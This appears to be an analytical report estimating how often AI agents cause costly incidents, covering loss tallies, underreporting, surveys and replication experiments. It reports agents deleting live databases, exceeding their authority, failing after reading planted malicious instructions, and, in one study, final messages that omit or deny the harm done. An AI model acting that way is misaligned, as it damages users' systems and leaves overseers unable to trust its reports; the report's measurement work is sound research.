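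*OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which draws on *The Guardian*, reports that OpenAI was using AI to search 50 petabytes of records and planned to add computing power. OpenAI itself put the cost at more than $500,000 a day. At $500,000 a day, the total would reach $1 million in two days, $10 million in 20 days and $100 million in 200 days. Spending at that rate for the nine weeks from October 3 to December 5 would have come to more than $31 million. That figure is only an illustration, because OpenAI has not published a total or said how long the review will last.

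Some of this may not be direct loss. Finding out which systems the agents changed counts, because it is part of repairing the damage. The review is also meant to find weaknesses in OpenAI's safeguards, and money spent on improving those safeguards would not count. There are no figures for the notified organizations' own costs, but if 100 of them each spent $10,000 on checks, that would add another $1 million.

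These events could be counted as one incident or many. Twenty days of the review, spread over 100 organizations, would cost $100,000 each, so no single event's share would pass $1 million. The rule on common causes points to a single incident if the same failure of safeguards lay behind the events, but OpenAI has not published enough to prove that it did. Counting one incident is still more reasonable, because OpenAI is paying for one search through one set of records and the bill can't be sensibly divided between victims.

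### Larger losses in which AI played a part

Most of the larger losses mentioned in discussions of AI failures fall outside the definition because the AI did not take the action that caused them.

Moonwell, a cryptocurrency lending service, lost $1.78 million after Claude Opus 4.6 helped write faulty code for the component that supplies it with prices. The component valued one asset far too low, which triggered a wave of forced sales. OECD's *AI-Generated Code Error Causes $1.78M Loss in DeFi Protocol Moonwell* classifies this as an AI incident but acknowledges that a human developer could have made the same mistake. The loss would also count under the wider rule of Ezell and colleagues. This report excludes it because the losses came from finished code that contained no AI model. Including it would mean including every loss from a bug in software that a model helped write, and the total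 would then mostly measure how much software people write with AI.

Axios' *AI sticker shock hits corporate America* (2026) reports an even larger sum, on weaker evidence. It quotes an AI consultant who said a client spent half a billion dollars in one month after failing to limit employees' use of Claude. Axios does not name the client, and the consultant is the only source for the figure. Even if the figure is accurate, the spending came from many employees using a product their company had given them without a cap, rather than from an agent error large enough to explain the total.

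In November 2026, several large American banks and the National Security Agency had outages within days of each other. Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, reports that the office of Senator Mark Warner linked these outages to badly implemented security patches. AI models had been finding software flaws faster than companies could safely repair them. Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors to work alongside 3,000 of its own staff on fixing flaws exposed by Anthropic's Mythos model.

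On this evidence, the outages do not count as agent-caused incidents, because the models found the flaws but people approved and installed the patches. Forlini notes that responsibility is still hard to assign, partly because it is unclear what information the AI tools gave the people who approved the patches. Bad advice from a tool would not change the classification, but the outages would count if an agent had installed a faulty patch itself. The outages have no published cost.

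The Binance theft is the hardest case and by far the largest. Thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange in late October 2026, and the FBI blamed North Korea, The Record reported in November. Binance's own investigation, which Futurism covered the same month, describes months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool.

The tally excludes the Binance theft because Binance described the tool as part of the preparations, along with steps that people took, but did not identify it as the cause of the transfer. If new evidence showed that the tool itself moved the money or took some other decisive step, the theft would count as an attack. It would still be of little use in estimating how often agents cause billion-dollar accidents.

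### The tally by size of loss

The table lists the recorded incidents from the smallest known loss to the largest, after those with no published cost.

| Incident | Direct loss | Source of the figure | Recovered | Agent's own action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit and SaaStr, July 2025 | Not published | None | The data | Yes |
| DataTalks.Club, early 2026 | Not published | None | The data | Yes |
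| PocketOS, April 2026 | Not published | None | The data | Yes |
| AWS outage, December 2025 | Not published | None | Not applicable | Probably; Amazon blames user error |
| Lobstar Wilde, February 2026 | About $40,000 | Reported sale by the recipient | Nothing | Yes |
| Accounting agent, reported September 2026 | About $50,000, plus disruption | Google Cloud and Mandiant | None reported | Yes |
| Codex, July 2026 | About $78,000 | Estimate relayed by Cross | None reported | Yes, on weak evidence |
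| Amazon author matching, reported July 2026 | $1.6 million to $1.8 million | *Financial Times*, from internal figures | None reported | Unclear |
| OpenAI's agents, 2026 | More than $500,000 a day, with no total | OpenAI | None reported | Yes |

A search of news reports, company statements and incident records up to early December 2026 found no confirmed agent incident with a direct loss above $10 million. The search was not exhaustive, so it may have missed one.

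| Direct loss above | Supported by the evidence | Possible | AI involved, but outside the definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 1 (OpenAI) | 1 (Amazon author matching) | Moonwell, the unnamed Claude customer, Binance |
| $10 million | 0 | 1 (OpenAI) | The unnamed Claude customer, Binance |
| $100 million | 0 | 0 | The unnamed Claude customer, Binance |
| $1 billion | 0 | 0 | Binance |

OpenAI's place in the first row depends on counting the review as a repair cost and the agents' actions as one incident. An analyst who rejected either choice could reasonably report no confirmed incident above $1 million. One who accepted both and also treated Amazon's project as an agent would report two. The "possible" column leaves out incidents that have no cost figure, including the AWS outage.

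## How many incidents go unreported

The reporting factor is the true number of incidents divided by the number publicly recorded. If agents had caused 50 incidents costing more than $1 million each and two were publicly recorded, the factor would be 25. Nobody has measured it for agents, and the available evidence gives only a rough idea of its size.

### From an event to a public record

An incident has to get through five steps to reach a catalogue:

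1. Detection: somebody notices the harm. A deleted live database is obvious within minutes, but an agent that pays some invoices twice may escape notice until an audit. Amazon's author-matching project ran over budget for five months before anyone noticed.
2. Attribution: somebody works out that an agent did it. This is difficult if the agent was using an employee's login. A commentator quoted by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, says most organizations can't tell what their agents have accessed or decided. Mistakes also go the other way, as when a headline blamed an agent for a Swedish broadcaster's human error.
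3. Disclosure: somebody who knows tells outsiders. The founder of PocketOS did so himself, whereas Amazon's overspend came out through internal figures that reached a newspaper. The company whose accounting agent ran up a $50,000 cloud bill is still unnamed.
4. Press coverage: a journalist finds the story worth writing.
5. Cataloguing: an editor or a program finds the coverage, decides that it fits the rules and doesn't merge it with an older record.

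An incident must pass every step to be reported, so the share of incidents reported is the product of the shares that pass each step. The table uses invented shares to compare a small private loss with a large public one.

| Share that survives (illustrative) | $20,000 data loss inside one company | $100 million outage of a public service |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 80% | 100% |
| Attribution to an agent | 50% | 80% |
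| Disclosure | 5% | 75% |
| Press coverage | 40% | 100% |
| Cataloguing | 75% | 100% |
| All five steps | 0.6% | 60% |
| Reporting factor | 167 | 1.7 |

With these shares, the catalogues would contain 60 of 10,000 small incidents and 6 of 10 large ones. Large incidents would make up 9% of the records but only 0.1% of the events. Analysts therefore can't read the distribution of costs from the catalogues and need a separate reporting factor for each size of loss.

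Unusual incidents also get more attention. Several outlets covered the trading agent Lobstar Wilde, although its mistake cost only about $40,000, because a program that gives money to a stranger makes a good story. An agent that spent the same amount on unneeded servers would probably have received no coverage.

### What company filings can reveal

Companies listed in the United States must tell investors about important losses, so their filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) may include costly incidents. Two teams have compared these filings with the incident catalogues.

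Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, started with 1,389 incidents from the AI Incident Database dated 2019 to 2026. In 307 of them, they identified a US-listed company that had developed or deployed the system. These incidents involved 21 companies, and Alphabet and Meta accounted for 167 of the 307. For most of the rest, the researchers could not confidently identify the organization (400), or the incident involved a generic or individual actor (398) or a private company (243).

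For each matched incident, they searched the company's annual, quarterly and current reports over the following 12 months:

- 4 incidents (1.3%) appeared in a filing that identified the event;
- 3 appeared only through a legal consequence, such as a lawsuit or an investigation;
- 278 had only general warnings about the same technology or type of harm;
- 22 had no related language at all.

To check the search, Chincholikar and Chawla read in full the relevant filings for 40 incidents from the last two groups and found no missed disclosures. By the same logic as the rule of three, the true share of missed disclosures could still be as high as about 7%. They did not search earnings calls, unfiled press releases or court dockets, where some companies may have discussed an incident.

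The few disclosures mostly concerned legal proceedings and financial effects, including losses of about $304 million at Zillow and $478 million at General Motors' Cruise unit. Neither loss came from an agent as this report uses the term. Zillow had relied on an algorithm to price homes, and Cruise ran driverless cars.

The other 300 incidents may have been costly even though companies didn't disclose them, and the companies may not have broken the law. The legal test for disclosure is materiality, meaning whether a reasonable investor would probably consider the information important. A $100 million loss would be less than 0.1% of Amazon's quarterly revenue and might well go unmentioned. The largest companies could therefore have losses above even the second of this report's thresholds without mentioning them in their filings.

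In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) examined whether companies involved in incidents had warned investors about that type of risk. They combined three general catalogues into a set of 9,001 incidents and collected 18,229 filings from 328 companies. For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had filings both before and after the event. Language models sorted the incidents and the passages in the filings into the same 24 risk types, and people checked samples.

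For 950 of the 1,901 incidents (50%), no company involved disclosed that type of risk either before the event or in its next filing. The share is lower for system failures (errors, unreliable behavior and security weaknesses), where it fell from 61% in 2016–19 to 19% in 2024–26. But companies can disclose a risk without reporting a loss. Meta's annual report of January 2026, for example, mentions "errors, and other issues related to AI agents" as something that could happen. Companies themselves reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents (1.7%), close to the 1.3% that Chincholikar and Chawla found.

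Allmendinger and colleagues point out that they observed disclosures, not costs, so an incident with no matching disclosure may have cost the company nothing, or the company may not have disclosed the cost. Their sample also excludes private companies such as OpenAI, which is linked to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet.

We can't estimate the share of incidents that go unreported from either study, because both teams began with incidents that were already public. To estimate it, researchers would need to search filings for losses caused by agents that are missing from the catalogues. Even that would reveal little about small or private firms.

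### What surveys measure

Surveys can capture incidents that companies never disclosed, because respondents can usually answer without naming their employer. The News International's *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent went rogue* (2026) reports on a poll of 685 chief information officers in eight countries. Harris Poll conducted it for Dataiku, which sells software for building and managing AI systems and so benefits if companies worry about their agents. Among UK respondents, 53% said they had seen an agent "break company policy in ways that hit their business or their customers", compared with 31% across all eight countries. The quoted wording is the article's paraphrase of the survey question.

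The article does not give the number of UK respondents. If Harris divided its sample evenly, there were about 86, and the 53% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. Sampling error alone therefore probably doesn't explain the gap between the UK and the other countries. British firms may have more trouble with agents, or their executives may notice or admit more of it.

Other surveys with different wording have produced higher figures. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports a survey by the research firm EMA. *88% of UK firms have had an "agentic security incident"* (Kelly, 2026) reports a figure from the software company ServiceNow for the past year. An agent that opened a file it didn't need could count as acting out of scope without harming anyone.

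Dividing any of these percentages by a catalogue total would be a mistake, because the surveys count companies while the catalogues count events, and one company may have had one event or twenty. The Dataiku question also covers policy breaches with any effect on the business, even one as minor as a customer receiving the wrong email. If 530 of 1,000 firms had each seen one such breach, and one breach in 100 cost more than $1 million, there would be about five costly incidents. If one in 10,000 did, there would be about 0.05. The survey provides no basis for choosing between these figures.

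Two other results from the poll are more relevant to the reporting factor. Only 49% of the UK respondents could produce an audit trail of what an agent had done, and 68% said they would need more than 24 hours to detect a malicious AI. If these answers are accurate, many incidents never get past the first two steps, so no one can decide whether to disclose them.

### Estimating the missing incidents from two lists

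Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and later counting the marked fish in a second catch. The same method, called capture-recapture, can estimate how many incidents are missing from two lists. Let n1 and n2 be the lengths of the lists, m the number of incidents on both, and N the true total. If the lists are independent, the first should contain the same share of the second list's incidents as it does of all incidents, so m/n2 = n1/N. Rearranging gives:

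N = n1 × n2 / m

Suppose one list has 72 incidents, another has 81, and they share 36. The lengths match the numbers of harmful events in the two agent catalogues, but the overlap is invented. The estimated total is 72 × 81 / 36 = 162. The lists contain 117 different incidents, so 45 would be missing and the reporting factor would be about 1.4. The estimate is very sensitive to the overlap, and would double to 324 if the lists shared only 18 incidents.

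The estimate is too low if both lists depend on the same press coverage. Suppose agents caused 1,000 incidents, journalists covered 162 of them, and both lists draw only on that coverage. The first list includes 72 of the 162 (44%) and the second includes 81 (50%). If they choose independently among the covered incidents, they will share about 22% of the 162, or 36. The formula then gives 162, the number of incidents the press covered, instead of 1,000. The two lists together contain 117 distinct incidents, so the true reporting factor is 1,000/117, or about 8.5. If the lists had been independent across all 1,000 incidents, they would have shared only about six.

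Catalogues that draw on the news, such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor, have this problem to some degree. Mengesha and colleagues treat the catalogues' counts as a lower bound on harm. Even two lists with different sources tend to overlap too much, because a large or strange incident is likely to appear on both.

Some errors raise the estimate instead. If one list calls an event "Replit" and the other calls it "SaaStr", an analyst may fail to match them, which lowers m and raises N. Differences in scope have the same effect, so a comparison of the Agent Incident Registry with ROGUE-AI should include only the years and kinds of event that both cover.

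A second list of incidents that did not depend on the press would help most in estimating how many go unreported. PocketOS and DataTalks.Club both got their data back with help from their hosting companies. A hosting company's log of emergency restorations or an insurer's claims file would include deletions that no journalist heard about.

### Correcting counts as epidemiologists do

Public health agencies also work with late and incomplete reports. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, April 2026) adapts these agencies' methods to AI incidents. Its model makes three corrections in sequence.

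The first correction is for reporting delay, which nearly always makes the most recent months look safer than they were. Self-driving incidents, for instance, took an average of 170 days to be reported. To illustrate the correction, suppose past records show that only 40% of incidents enter a database within three months. If the database has 10 incidents from the latest three months, the final count will probably be about 25.

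The next correction divides the number of incidents by exposure, or by a proxy if exposure hasn't been measured. For self-driving cars, Abraham and colleagues used miles driven in California. For deepfakes, they used the number of GitHub users who had bookmarked eight popular deepfake tools, giving older bookmarks less weight.

Finally, the model adjusts for public attention. For deepfakes, the researchers fitted a regression with Google searches for "deepfake" as the measure of attention. In simplified form, with *a* and *b* estimated from the data, it is:

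log(expected incidents) = log(exposure) + a + b × search interest

Months with more incidents than the equation predicts count as higher-risk months. Recorded deepfake incidents surged in 2023, but the adjusted series rose earlier, in March 2022.

Search interest is an imperfect correction because it responds to real harm as well as to fashion. If an agent deleted a bank's records, searches for "AI agent" would jump, and the model would attribute part of a real increase in harm to increased attention. None of the corrections can recover incidents that never became public. If only 5% of incidents are reported each year, the model may get the trend right but still estimate 20 times too few incidents.

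The researchers compared press-based counts of self-driving incidents with California's fuller record, since companies testing self-driving cars there must report every collision within ten days. From January 2019 to February 2025, the AI Incident Database recorded at most four self-driving incidents a month, and none in 54% of months. The state received at least one collision report every month and as many as 22. The correlation between the two series was only 0.12, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Allowing for a two-month lag raised it to 0.20, which was still not statistically significant.

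The ratio of the two counts doesn't measure underreporting, because the state's figures include minor bumps and the database also covers other places. The correlation is weak partly because a series that averages fewer than one incident a month varies a lot by chance. Even so, the test is a strong reason not to treat a rise or fall in press-based counts of agent incidents as a change in risk. Abraham and colleagues concluded that the model alone can't determine the level of risk and that experts who know how companies use the technology have to interpret its results.

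### Assumed reporting factors

None of these methods produces a reporting factor for agents, so any estimate has to assume one. The ranges below are judgments based on how hard it is to hide losses of each size.

| Direct loss above | Assumed reporting factor | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 3 to 100 | Many companies can absorb such a loss and have no duty to publish it |
| $100 million | 1 to 5 | Customers, insurers or investors usually notice, but the largest companies may not have to report it |
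| $1 billion | 1 to 1.5 | The loss itself is hard to hide, though the agent's role may not be |

The evidence supports one incident above $1 million, OpenAI's. The actual number would then be between 3 and 100, but the real uncertainty is wider because a count of one is partly due to chance.

Multiplying by the underreporting factor doesn't work for the two higher thresholds, because their recorded counts are zero. Underreporting instead makes a clean record weaker evidence that incidents are rare. By the rule of three, a count of zero is consistent with an expected number of recorded incidents as high as three. If only one incident in five is recorded, the expected total could be as high as 15.

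### Reporting duties in the EU and California

Laws that require companies to report AI incidents should reduce the reporting factor, but those in force in December 2026 will probably reveal few agent failures. Since August 2025, Article 55 of the EU's AI Act has required providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office. Article 73 requires reports to national authorities about "high-risk" systems, which include those for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring. The Act originally set Article 73 to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main high-risk rules, which would leave Article 73 with few systems to cover until those rules take effect.

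California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. According to Mengesha and colleagues, it covers only a handful of developers of the most advanced models, and only catastrophic harms, security breaches and losses of control. A similar New York law takes effect in 2027. The wholesaler from the earlier example would not have to report the deletion by its agent under the California law, because it doesn't develop such models. It probably wouldn't have to report it in the EU either, since tidying up databases is not normally a high-risk use.

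Mengesha and colleagues add that neither the EU nor California requires the reports to be made public. The reporting duties will therefore raise the number of incidents in catalogues only if authorities publish the reports or companies choose to disclose the incidents publicly themselves.

A mandatory reporting law could raise counts sharply without any change in risk. Suppose agents cause 100 incidents a year and five become public. If a new law brings another 45 into the open, the count rises tenfold, from 5 to 50, even though agents still cause 100 incidents. The reporting factor, which is the ratio of all incidents to public ones, falls from 20 to 2. Analysts can separate changes in reporting from changes in risk if each record shows how the incident first became public. They can then continue the old series with only the incidents that journalists or victims revealed, and start a new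 one for incidents known only from mandatory reports.

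## How often agents cause harm per task

Incident counts can hide a change in risk when exposure also changes, but software agents have no agreed unit of exposure like the miles driven by cars. Abraham and colleagues found that the monthly count of incidents involving driverless cars in California barely changed from December 2020 to November 2024, while the number per million miles drifted down. The decline could be due to chance, but the counts alone would not have shown it. Rates for severe events also require a lot of exposure. According to *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026), it takes hundreds of millions of miles to demonstrate a difference in safety between cars when the outcome is a serious crash.

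### Which unit to divide by

| Unit | Where it helps | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Comparing kinds of work | A task can be a one-line edit or a week's project |
| Tool call (one command, query or payment) | Analyzing developers' logs | Most calls are harmless, and harm can come from a sequence of them |
| Agent-hour | Long runs without supervision | A faster agent does more in an hour |
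| Deployed agent | Checking who has access to what | One agent runs once a month, another all day |
| Company-year | Pricing insurance | It stays the same when a company gives its agents more work |

The choice of unit matters because the same activity looks very different in different units. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) covers a marketplace that passes customers' requests to models from dozens of developers. In November 2026, customers' access keys that behaved like agents accounted for 79% of all tokens (the pieces of text that models process) but only 21% of requests. Hours can also mislead, because one person can run many agents at once. OpenAI reports that by June 2026 the heaviest 1% of users among its staff regularly ran more than 60 hours of agent work in a single day.

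An agent can seem much safer when harm is measured per tool call instead of per session. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen et al., 2026) cites a collection of 6,000 coding sessions with more than 355,000 tool calls, or about 59 per session. If one such session in 10,000 did harm, the rate per tool call would be about one in 590,000.

The task is the most useful unit here because the available experiments measure harm per session, with one task in each. A rate per task also converts easily into a rate per company. If one task in 50,000 does harm and a company gives its agents 5,000 tasks a year, it should expect 0.1 incidents a year. However, tasks are hard to count. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) explains that the company can follow whole sessions in its own product, Claude Code, but can't reliably group the separate requests it receives from agents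 its customers have built.

### How much use grew in 2026

OpenAI reported more than 1.6 million weekly users of its agent Codex in early March, according to Fortune (2026), and more than 5 million by June 2 in *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026). Its counts reached 10 million in July and 20 million in late August, according to the Chinese business site Huxiu's *OpenAI Codex活跃用户破2000万，Claude Code增速放缓* (2026). The last doubling probably overstates the growth. Huxiu also cites an outside tracker's estimate that Codex grew by only 20.8% in the four weeks to August 10, and the July figures included a related product, ChatGPT Work.

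*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) analyzes OpenAI's usage data and reports that weekly Codex users grew more than fivefold from January 1 to June 1. Over roughly the same period, the share of individual Codex users who requested a task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose almost tenfold. Each week, more than 10% of users ran three or more agents at the same time at some point. Among OpenAI's active organizational users, 17.3% had used Codex in the previous 28 days, compared with fewer than 1% of individual users. Only 60.3% of exchanges with Codex involved a tool, so not all of this activity exposes anyone to an agent incident.

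Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, and that the share of GitHub projects with signs of coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025.

OpenAI and Anthropic both sell agents, so an outside source is a useful check. OpenRouter processed 25 times as many tokens from December 2025 to November 2026 as in the previous twelve months, and agents' share of those tokens rose from 19% to 79% during the year. Some of that growth may be due to OpenRouter's success as a business. Tokens also grow faster than actions, because an agent rereads its earlier instructions and results at every step.

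None of these sources counts the companies that let agents change live systems, which is the denominator an insurer would most want. Spending is a poor substitute because prices are falling quickly. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) puts the growth in business spending on the most advanced AI at more than 300% in 2025, but use can grow much faster than spending. On OpenRouter, paid tokens grew 52-fold from early January to late November 2026, while spending on them grew 8.4-fold.

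### Whether incidents grew faster than use

Recorded incidents have probably grown more slowly than the use of agents. Wang and colleagues' catalogue has 63 eligible incidents from 2025 and 136 from the first ten months of 2026, so the average number per month rose 2.6-fold. The number of Codex users alone grew by more than that between January and June.

Accidents that did real harm numbered at most 13 in 2025 and at least 49 in the first ten months of 2026, so their monthly rate rose at least 4.5-fold. Whether the risk rose or fell depends on whether it is measured per token or per task. As a hypothetical example, if tokens rose 25-fold because agents did five times as many tasks and used five times as many tokens on each, a 4.5-fold rise in accidents would mean the risk was 82% lower per token but only 10% lower per task.

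Trout and colleagues built an index of incidents relative to use and also found that use was rising substantially faster than incidents. Their index mixes near misses with real harm and relies mostly on data about consumers, so it is weak evidence about agents inside companies. Tang and colleagues provide more direct evidence about coding agents. In 20,574 real sessions from 2024 to 2026, they found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected or objected to what the agent had done. The rate of these episodes fell over time, but a growing share involved agents breaking explicit rules or misreporting their own work.

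Of those episodes, 90.5% were minor, resulting in wasted effort and lost trust rather than irreversible damage to a system. A language model graded the severity, and its grades matched those of human experts only 64% of the time, so the remaining 9.5%, or about seven episodes per hundred sessions, can't be used as a rate of serious harm.

### Three steps from a task to harm

Since nobody has measured the rate of harm per task directly, it helps to split it into parts that someone could measure:

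harm per task = chance of meeting a hazard × chance of a wrong action, given the hazard × chance that the action does damage before someone stops it

In the wholesaler's case from the first section, the hazard is a live order database that looks like an unused one. The wrong action is the command to delete it. Damage follows if no approval step blocks the command and nobody restores the data in time. Multiplying the probabilities of these three steps, each given the steps before it, gives the exact rate of harm per task as long as every harmful task passes through all three.

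Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, propose a similar formula for the expected loss from one automated decision:

E[Loss] = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]

Here F is a failure of the system, H is harm, S is the size of the loss, and A is the level of automation, from 0 to 1. P(F) covers the first two steps above, the hazard and the wrong action. P(H | F, A) covers the third step and is the chance that a failure leads to harm at a given level of automation. The last term is the average loss when harm occurs.

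The formula separates two ways a company can reduce risk. It can buy a model that makes fewer mistakes, or it can make mistakes less likely to take effect. Srivastava and Sah show that if every failure that gets carried out does harm, P(H | F, A) is the chance that a failure gets carried out. That chance depends on who makes the final decision, how easily a person can override the system and how quickly anyone notices a problem. They score these three from 0 to 1 and use the highest score as A, reasoning that one weak control is enough to let a failure through.

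Two of the paper's assumptions fit agents poorly. The first is that a failure always does harm once it is carried out, but at PocketOS, recovering the deleted data prevented much of the loss. The second is that the level of automation does not affect how often the system fails. An agent that works unsupervised usually takes on longer tasks and reaches more systems, so it probably encounters more hazards. The paper also has no data on agents. Its main example is a 2012 loss at the trading firm Knight Capital. The paper calculates a 98% chance of failure by setting the expected loss equal to the actual loss, but one event can't support such a figure.

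### How often tasks contain a hazard

The first step is the least known of the three. The closest figure from real use is Anthropic's finding that 0.8% of 998,481 sampled tool calls appeared irreversible. Most irreversible actions, such as sending an ordinary email to a customer, are not hazards. The rate also depends heavily on whether it is measured per call or per session. If irreversible calls were spread randomly over sessions of 59 calls, about 38% of sessions would contain at least one.

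Even when a hazard is present, an agent may never come across it. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) reports experiments in which researchers planted hazards in agents' surroundings and recorded whether the agents read them. Agents read planted malicious instructions in 53.4% of runs. They failed in 20.4% of those runs and in 0.2% of the others.

Failure rates over all runs can make a more thorough agent look more dangerous, because it reads the planted text more often. For the type of hazard that the paper labels "authority", one of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 luna failed about equally often when they had read the planted text, in 41% and 42% of runs. Over all runs, the Qwen model failed in 26% and luna in 39%, because luna read the text in 92% of runs and the Qwen model in 54%.

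### What happens when agents meet a known hazard

The best evidence on the second step comes from an experiment that Wang and colleagues based on their catalogue. They created 108 offline replications of 96 reported incidents. Each replication has an incident version, which contains the hazard reported as the cause, and nearly all have at least one control. The matched control keeps the task but removes the hazard.

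In the scenario based on the Replit incident, the agent has to repair a broken search function during a change freeze. The project's tests use the same database as the live site, so an agent that runs them to check its repair erases 1,206 live records. In the control, the tests use a temporary database. The models erased the records in about half of the incident sessions and in none of the 15 control sessions.

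Five models ran three times in each version. A program then inspected the files, records and payments to decide whether harm had occurred, because agents often misreport what they have done.

| Model | All incident sessions | Control sessions | Incidents without an attacker | Incidents with an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 18% | 0% | 20% | 16% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 25% | 0% | 24% | 26% |
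| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19% | 1% | 26% | 13% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 31% | 1% | 31% | 32% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 0% | 29% | 37% |

Agents rarely did the same damage without the hazard, as the gap between the incident and control columns shows. This is strong evidence that the hazards caused the harm, and it supports multiplying the three steps. For operational failures, the relevant range is 20% to 31%, from the column without an attacker.

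Harm rates vary widely around the average, depending on the hazard. All five models did harm in 18 of the replications, and none did in 51. Differences between replications explain 75% of the variation in harm rates, compared with 2% for differences between models. A company could therefore learn more about its risk by looking for shared databases and overly broad permissions than by comparing these five models.

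Wang and colleagues also report that they reproduced the harm in 89% of the replications, but this figure does not measure how often current agents fail. It counts a replication as successful if the harm occurred even once, and it includes cases where only older or weaker models caused the harm, or where it occurred only after the researchers revised the setup.

Claude Sonnet 5.5, a newer model, caused harm in 12% of incident sessions on 63 replications (95% confidence interval 9% to 18%), compared with 15% to 35% for the other five models on the same set. The other 45 replications are missing because Anthropic's safety filter blocked 30 and a setup error left out 15. If the filter also blocks such sessions in real use, the 12% may overstate the model's risk on the full set.

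Specific warnings also reduced harm. For each model, Wang and colleagues took the 7 to 11 replications in which it did harm most reliably, in 85% to 98% of sessions, and added a note after every tool output. When the note named both the hazard and its consequence, such as that the tests erase the live database, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did harm in only 1 of 40 sessions and the other models in at most 62%. A note of equal length that did not mention the hazard left the rate at 83% to 98%, and restating the rule in the user's message left it at 67% to 80%. Someone has to know about the hazard to write such a warning, which limits its use in practice.

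The wording of a task affects how often an agent exceeds its authority, even without a planted trap. In *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), Claude Code exceeded its authority in 17.1% of runs on a set of harmless tasks when the instructions didn't state what the user permitted, and in no runs when they did.

These percentages don't measure how often agents cause harm on ordinary tasks. Wang and colleagues chose hazards that had each already led to a reported incident, and they picked cases to cover many kinds of failure, not to match how often agents meet them. If agents cause harm in 25% of tasks that contain such a hazard, these hazards would lead to harm in one task in 400 if one task in 100 contained one, but in only one in 4 million if one in a million did. The simulations may also differ from real products. When the researchers ran ten of the replications in the actual Codex and Claude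 Code products, each product did harm in 3 of 30 sessions, and all the harm came from a single replication.

### How often someone stops the damage

People supervise much of what agents do, which should lower the third factor. Anthropic estimates that 73% of tool calls had a person involved in some way and that 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard. People were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, where supervision would probably matter more. Experienced users of Claude Code let it act without any approvals in more than 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5%, but an interruption only helps if it comes before the harmful command, and the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds.

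Wang and colleagues tested user approval under ideal conditions, with a simulated user who approved only actions that the task called for. None of the five models did any harm in 135 sessions in total, but a real person would miss some harmful requests. GPT-5.6-luna also finished fewer of its tasks with approvals (26%) than without any defense (40%).

Damage can also continue because nobody learns about it. In 77 of Gemini 3.5 Flash's 136 harmful sessions, the agent's final message left out the harm or denied it. A supervisor who reads only that message would have no reason to restore the backup.

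### An illustrative number of incidents

Suppose that companies give agents 10 million tasks, that one task in 10,000 contains a serious hazard, and that 20% of those tasks end in harm. The 20% combines the second and third steps, for instance a wrong action in 40% of cases, half of which someone stops or reverses. The result is:

10,000,000 × 1/10,000 × 20% = 200 incidents

All three inputs are invented, although the 20% is in line with the replication results. The table varies each input by a factor of ten, first one at a time and then all together.

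| Change | Tasks | Tasks with a hazard | Share of those ending in harm | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 million | 1 in 10,000 | 20% | 200 |
| Fewer tasks | 1 million | 1 in 10,000 | 20% | 20 |
| More tasks | 100 million | 1 in 10,000 | 20% | 2,000 |
| Rarer hazards | 10 million | 1 in 100,000 | 20% | 20 |
| More common hazards | 10 million | 1 in 1,000 | 20% | 2,000 |
| Less harm | 10 million | 1 in 10,000 | 2% | 20 |
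| More harm | 10 million | 1 in 10,000 | 100% (the maximum) | 1,000 |
| All three low | 1 million | 1 in 100,000 | 2% | 0.2 |
| All three high | 100 million | 1 in 1,000 | 100% | 100,000 |

The replications put some limits on the share of hazards that end in harm, at least for unsupervised agents and known hazards. There is no comparable evidence on how often hazards occur, so a survey of hazards in ordinary tasks would narrow the estimate more than further tests of how agents respond to hazards.

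Recorded incidents provide a rough check on the starting point, which implies one harmful task in 50,000. If people gave agents a billion tasks in the first ten months of 2026, a little over one a week for each of 20 million users, that rate would produce 20,000 harmful incidents. Wang and colleagues' catalogue contains between 49 and 62 accidents with real harm from those months, or about one for every 320 to 410 predicted. Underreporting could explain this gap if most of the incidents were small and private. But it would also appear if hazards were a hundred times rarer than assumed and one accident in three or four reached the catalogue.

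## Losses from algorithmic trading errors

Financial firms have used software to trade for decades, and regulators have published the losses from some of its failures. In algorithmic trading, a program sets the timing, price or size of orders with little or no human involvement. This makes it a useful reference class for agents, because the software trades real money at machine speed and the firm usually can't reverse the trades. Loss figures are also available, unlike for most agent incidents, because a mistaken trade has a market price.

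### Knight Capital

On August 1, 2012, the US broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million from about 45 minutes of unintended trading. Knight handled about 10% of trading in listed US shares at the time. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the loss to a program called SMARS, which split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges.

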